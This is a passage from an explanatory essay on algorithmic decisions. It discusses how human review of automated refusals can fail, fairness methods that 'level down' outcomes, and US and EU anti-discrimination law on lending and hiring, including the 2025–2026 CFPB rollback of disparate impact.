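Green describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that produced so many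 false matches.

### What could improve review

Organisations can change many of the conditions that make review fail. Wagner et al. (2025) ask whether reviewers have enough time, what data they see, what options they have and who is liable for their decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the software should not damage a reviewer's career, for example by making them miss a productivity target. If reversing a refusal takes ten minutes and confirming it takes ten seconds, a reviewer will probably confirm too many refusals, even with full authority to reverse them.

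Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the software, and when they see it matters. The radiologists had independent evidence but saw the suggested rating at the same time. Green, though sceptical of oversight, cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. A loan officer, for example, could read the payslips and record a view before the score appears. Colorado's law requires reviewers to consider primary evidence but doesn't require them to do so before they see the software's output.

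Explaining the software's output doesn't reliably help people catch its errors. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

An organisation can test whether a reviewer catches errors by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work, taking care that no real person receives the result. If the reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 26% and 55%. The test also needs correct decisions, to measure how often the reviewer overturns them. Three wrongful reversals in 100 would be consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. In the original example, review adds errors on balance if that rate is above 2.1%, so 100 cases are too few to show whether review helps. A large bank could pool results from many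 officers to get a larger sample.

Testing would also identify the best reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Reviewers need feedback to improve, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they got none. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

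Another option is to review only the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions are uncertain and contain 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer would correct 12 of those and wrongly overturn about 5 correct decisions, leaving 43 errors in total instead of 58, while checking a fifth as many decisions. But *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that a lender's staff may use such reviews to refuse loans the model would have granted, and may do so more often for protected groups. The lender would need to check the reversals for that pattern. This approach is also unavailable where the law requires a person to approve every refusal.

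### Sign-off for the sake of accountability

Human sign-off has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing discrimination. A refused applicant can ask an officer what the officer considered and why it wasn't enough. On this view, sign-off may be worth having even if it adds a few errors, particularly when someone could lose their home or liberty.

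This is a reasonable argument for sign-off when the officer has examined the case and could have decided otherwise. It does not justify a token signature, because an officer who spent four seconds on a file can give no reasons beyond those the software supplied. If a bank gives one officer 300 refusals to sign in a morning, the manager who set that workload should have to answer for the errors too.

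## Rules against worsening one group's outcomes to benefit another

A bank whose model refuses one ethnic group more often than another can close the gap by refusing more people from the group refused less often. This is called levelling down, and it helps nobody who was already refused. Some researchers want a rule against it. In some settings, American law goes further and limits how much an organisation may consider race or sex when closing a gap by any method.

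### A rule that no group may lose

The rule compares a proposed system, *d*, with a baseline, *d*₀, which is usually the system already in use. If U_g is the expected outcome for group *g*, the organisation may adopt the new system only if:

U_g(d) ≥ U_g(d₀) for every group g

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) states the same condition in terms of risk, requiring that the fairer model's expected error for each group be no higher than the baseline model's.

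Suppose a screening test detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, and 1,000 people in each group have cancer. A hospital could equalise the two rates in three ways:

| Change | Detected in A | Detected in B | Missed in total | Name | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 700 | 400 | Baseline | Allowed |
| Raise B to 90% | 900 | 900 | 200 | Levelling up | Allowed |
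| Move both to 80% | 800 | 800 | 400 | Transfer | Forbidden |
| Lower A to 70% | 700 | 700 | 600 | Levelling down | Forbidden |

All three changes get a perfect score on a measure of the gap alone. The rule forbids the transfer because 100 more people in group A would go undiagnosed, even though the total number of missed cancers stays the same.

The rule doesn't require anyone to close the gap. A hospital that left the rates at 90% for group A and 70% for group B would comply, and so would one that raised group A's rate to 95% and did nothing for group B. The rule is useful only alongside some other duty to help group B.

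Levelling up can also cause harm that the detection rate doesn't measure. The hospital might lower the score at which it sends members of group B for a scan. Among 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, this might find 20 more cancers and send 1,000 more healthy people for scans. Group B is better off only if finding one cancer is worth 50 unnecessary scans. That may be true of a deadly cancer but not a slow-growing one, so whoever writes the rule has to specify which outcomes count and how much weight each gets.

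An inspector could check compliance by running the old and new systems on the same past cases and comparing the results for each group, but a small decline in a small group might go unnoticed. If the records contain only 200 known cancers in group B, for example, a measured detection rate of 70% could be wrong by about six points either way.

### Why fairness software levels down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common methods for making models fairer often worsen results for the better-off group unnecessarily. These methods equalize some rate between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. Equality alone doesn't determine the level of that rate, since a cancer test satisfies it by finding either every cancer in both groups or none. The software therefore picks the level that loses the least accuracy.

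Changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy the least, since many of them are wrong anyway. To raise group B's rate to 90%, the software would have to relabel many people it had predicted with high confidence to be healthy. It loses less accuracy by relabelling a few uncertain cases in B as high risk and a few in A as low risk, so that the two rates meet somewhere in between.

Group B could have gained without group A's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues call any such unnecessary loss levelling down, even when the other group improves at the same time. By their definition, moving both groups to 80% is a true transfer only if something connects the two changes, such as a fixed number of scans.

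One study tested two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples from the toolkits' own guides. In both the income and credit risk prediction tasks, the software closed the gap between men's and women's rates by raising one and lowering the other. The standard reports showed only the gap, so a user would have seen it shrink without seeing that one sex's rate had fallen. An earlier study by Zietlow and colleagues found a worse result in image recognition, where most of the methods it examined reduced the average detection rate for every group.

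Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum performance levels, which they call minimum rate constraints. A health authority might require a test to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. The developer would have to improve results for group B, and making results worse for group A would not help meet the minimum. As the researchers raised the minimum on the income task, the lower group's rate climbed until it matched the higher group's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell substantially as the minimum approached 100%.

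A minimum is easier to enforce than the rule against losses because an inspector doesn't need to know how the old system performed. But it would also let a hospital save money by allowing group A to fall from 90% to 85%. A hospital could also reach any minimum by sending everyone for a scan, so the authority would need to limit false alarms as well. Mittelstadt and colleagues would accept a loss for one group if it was necessary to help another, which the rule against losses forbids.

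### Whether the model can see group membership

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, worked out mathematically when fairness constraints help or harm each group. They analysed the best model that is theoretically possible, so their results don't depend on a particular algorithm or on how much data a company has. A lender's unconstrained model approves an applicant if the probability of repayment, η, exceeds a threshold, *c*. With a fairness constraint, it approves the applicant if:

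η > c + λν

Here ν is positive for applicants who belong to or resemble the advantaged group, and negative for the others. The number λ sets the strength of the correction.

If the model has access to each applicant's group, correcting it for fairness raises the threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group. The correction therefore never reduces the disadvantaged group's approval rate or increases the advantaged group's, however the applicants are distributed and under any of three common definitions of fairness. The corrected model will normally break a rule against making any group worse off, unless the original model already met the fairness requirement.

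Approving more applicants from the disadvantaged group can also harm some of them. The extra borrowers are less likely to repay than those the lender already accepted, so a larger share of the group's borrowers may default and damage their credit records.

A model that isn't given group membership has to narrow the gap between groups using other characteristics, which can leave both groups worse off. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans, and the model approves 700 from group A and 400 from group B. Those approved include 300 people from A and 100 from B who live in one suburb and barely passed. If the model refuses everyone from that suburb, it approves 400 from A and 300 from B. The gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 10, but both groups get fewer loans. Yang and colleagues call the 100 people from B in that suburb masked candidates, because the model treats them as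 if they belonged to group A.

The model could instead approve people from another district who had narrowly failed, say 50 from A and 200 from B. Approvals would rise to 750 and 600, and the gap would narrow to 15 points. Which change it makes depends on a ratio:

ζ = (η − c)/ν

ζ is an applicant's distance from the threshold divided by how strongly the applicant's characteristics point to one group. If every applicant who resembles the advantaged group has a ζ no higher than that of every applicant who resembles the disadvantaged group, the model only withdraws approvals, so neither group's approval rate can rise. If the order is reversed, the model only adds approvals, so neither group's rate can fall.

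These conditions are demanding because they apply to every applicant, not just those near the threshold. Between the two extremes, a mild constraint can lower a group's approval rate while a stricter one raises it above its original level. A lender would have to test its own model to know which effect a given constraint would have.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or sex. This protects individuals from different treatment, but it also means American lenders must use models that don't consider race or sex. With these models, there is no mathematical guarantee against a fairness constraint harming the group it was meant to help, and it could reduce lending to that group.

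### Seventeen methods compared

Actual software falls short of the theoretical best. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods of reducing bias on eight tasks, including predicting credit risk and reoffending. The methods altered the training data, the training itself or the finished predictions. They used 11 measures of performance, such as accuracy, and four of fairness.

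Performance fell significantly in 53% of the scenarios, and fairness improved significantly in 46%. Both performance and fairness got worse in 25%. No method was best in every scenario, and the most successful one beat the others in only 30%.

The performance measures combine all groups, so these figures don't show how often a particular group ended up worse off. The datasets are also old or small. One comes from the 1994 US census, and another contains 1,000 German borrowers. The percentages don't reliably predict what would happen at a bank that tested several methods and kept the best, but they are a good reason not to accept a vendor's statement that it has "applied bias mitigation" as evidence.

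The choice of measure can also make a method look better than it is. In a lending test reported by *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a ratio that compared income groups fell from 2.778, a nearly threefold disparity against low-income borrowers, to 0.973, where 1 means equality. The ratio alone doesn't show whether low-income borrowers were treated better or the rest were treated worse. For example, a hypothetical model that predicted default for 50% of low-income borrowers and 18% of the rest would also have a ratio of 2.78. It could reach 1 by lowering the first rate to 18% or by raising the second to 50%. A regulator who wants to detect levelling down needs each group's rate before and after the change.

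*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn schools about struggling students, describes software methods that automatically treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. In a school with slightly fewer girls than boys, such a method would favour the girls even if the warning system had treated the boys worse.

### Ten jobs

Better medical screening can help every patient, but a company with ten jobs can't give more of them to both groups. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the company's software selects seven from group A and three from group B. The software penalises career breaks, which are more common in group B and don't affect how well people do the job. Without the penalty, it would choose five from each group. The company would hire better people and make fewer mistakes about both groups, but a strict rule against making either group worse off would forbid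 the change, because a group A applicant's chance of a job would fall from 7% to 5%.

Whether anyone has lost depends on the baseline. Suppose the company proposes a compromise that selects six people from A and four from B:

| Baseline | Jobs for A | Jobs for B | Who loses under the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current software | 7 | 3 | Group A, by one job |
| The recruiters who chose before the software | 6 | 4 | Nobody |
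| The software without the penalty | 5 | 5 | Group B, by one job |

People who want to keep the current baseline can point out that applicants from group A didn't design the software, and that losing a job hurts them as much as anyone else. A definite baseline is easy to check, while people may argue for years about what a fair system would have done. The rule also stops a company from meeting its target simply by rejecting good applicants from one group.

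The argument against the rule is that it protects whatever advantage a group has when measurement starts. Group A got its two extra jobs because of a faulty question. If the company must preserve them, the fault will disadvantage group B indefinitely. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who oppose levelling down in most cases, accept that it may be necessary to remove an unjustified advantage when resources are scarce. One of their examples is American college sport, where men's teams have historically received so much money that most colleges could not afford to give women's teams the same amount.

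The first argument is stronger for medical tests, where one patient's correct diagnosis rarely takes anything from another, and the second is stronger for jobs. A workable rule could forbid avoidable losses but exempt the loss of an advantage that came from discrimination, though someone would have to establish which advantages those are.

### American law on hiring tests

Disparate impact law gives American courts a way to do this. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a rejected applicant must first show that a hiring practice produces much worse results for a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying an equally useful alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. The penalty for career breaks would probably fail at the second step. Only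 disparate impact claims remain in Mobley v. Workday, the lawsuit over recruitment software.

The same act forbids employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race norming, a practice in which the federal employment service ranked people who took its aptitude test only against others of their own racial group. An employer therefore can't set a pass mark of 70 for women and 75 for men, even to correct for a test that underestimates women. Courts have yet to settle whether an algorithm's ranking of CVs counts as a test. If it does, employers can't use separate thresholds like those Yang and colleagues analysed.

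The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned levelling down. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. White candidates did much better than Black candidates, and no Black candidate could have been promoted immediately. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so nobody was promoted. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams sued.

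The court ruled for the firefighters, five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of race was discrimination, and that an employer may do so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A large gap in the results wasn't enough. The dissenting judges answered that the firefighters had no vested right to promotion and that the city had good reason to doubt the exam. In effect, they used a different baseline from the majority to judge whether the firefighters had been made worse off.

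The court also said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. A company therefore faces much less legal risk if it removes the penalty for career breaks while building a software tool than if it changes the ranking after seeing who came top.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can search for alternatives to a model by training many versions of it. Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The lender removes or reweights inputs, retrains the model each time, and keeps the versions that predict repayment about as well as the current one. One of these approves 59% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, which reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 11.

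Such alternatives are probably quite common, because models with similar accuracy can disagree about individuals, as the two models in the American college admissions experiment did. But a strict rule against losses would block the new lending model because white applicants lose one point, even though another group gains eight. That seems a poor result, particularly when white applicants' higher figure came from an arbitrary choice between equally good models.

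Searching for a less discriminatory model also requires data that lenders often lack. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about applicants' race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. The search could also continue indefinitely, since a lender can always train another version. A law requiring the least discriminatory model possible would therefore be hard to satisfy. It would be easier to check whether a lender had documented a search among reasonable alternatives, if the law required that instead.

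### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows (Executive Order 14281). That November, the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, the federal credit rule. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted its proposal, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The final rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

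In spring 2026 the bureau told Congress that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A model trained on past loans has no intentions, so such evidence would have to come from the people who built or chose it. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

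The CFPB mainly argues that the credit act, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, has no wording that provides for disparate impact, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the change as a return to the statute and criticizes theories "untethered to demonstrable causation". The textual argument is serious, since the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 partly because that act refers to the effects of a practice. But regulators had applied an effects test to credit since 1977, and Congress did not remove it when it amended the credit act in 2010.

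Courts will decide which reading is right, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes. Theirs is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, presents the plaintiffs' argument that in 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. Rouzer wrote for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents the plaintiffs.

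Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. To bring such a claim, an applicant who was denied a car loan or credit card has to persuade a court that the CFPB misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or rely on state law.

The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, a form of levelling up that lets lenders offer loans to an economically disadvantaged group that might not otherwise get them, while other customers keep their existing terms. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the rule as practically ending such programmes at for-profit lenders. The bureau also withdrew its guidance on them in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The objection to these programmes is that they can exclude someone in the same financial position because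 of race. This is a real drawback, although the excluded person's terms are no worse than before.

### States take different directions

Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on 17 September 2026 that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, employment, housing, education and health care, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). Colorado, by contrast, had repealed its duty of care against algorithmic discrimination before the duty took effect.

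New Jersey has gone furthest, with a disparate impact rule that its Division on Civil Rights adopted on 15 December 2025. The rule covers employment, housing and home lending, including automated decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association objects that a borrower can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that the gap is statistically meaningful. It also objects that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association says the safest way to comply is to take race into account in lending, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported them.

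The association has a good point about statistics, because census figures may suggest a disparity that a lender's model didn't cause if the lender's applicants differ from the state's population. Its complaint about the burden of proof is weaker, because the lender has the model and the data while a refused borrower has neither. A record of the versions it tested would give the lender evidence. The harder legal question is whether choosing among those versions by their effect on racial groups counts as taking race into account. The lender would apply the chosen model identically to everyone, but would have chosen it partly because of race.

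### Positive action in the EU

Disparate impact is known in EU law as indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A practice is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would work as well, so considering alternatives is part of the same test.

EU law also permits positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice of the European Union has limited it in cases about public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider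 each man's circumstances and could choose him if they outweighed the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate.

If the company with ten jobs were a public employer in the EU, it could therefore prefer a woman for the last job when she and a man were equally qualified. But it couldn't safely automate that choice, and someone would have to look at both candidates, because a program that always broke ties in favour of women would work much like Bremen's rule.

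European courts also restrict levelling down more than American courts have. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them to everyone, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. *Cresco* (2019) concerned an Austrian law that made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of certain churches. The EU court held, by contrast, that until Austria changed the law, employers had to give the same benefit to other workers who asked for it. Austria then abolished the Good Friday holiday for everyone and instead let each worker choose the date of one day of their existing annual leave, so the worker who had won the case got no extra holiday from then on.
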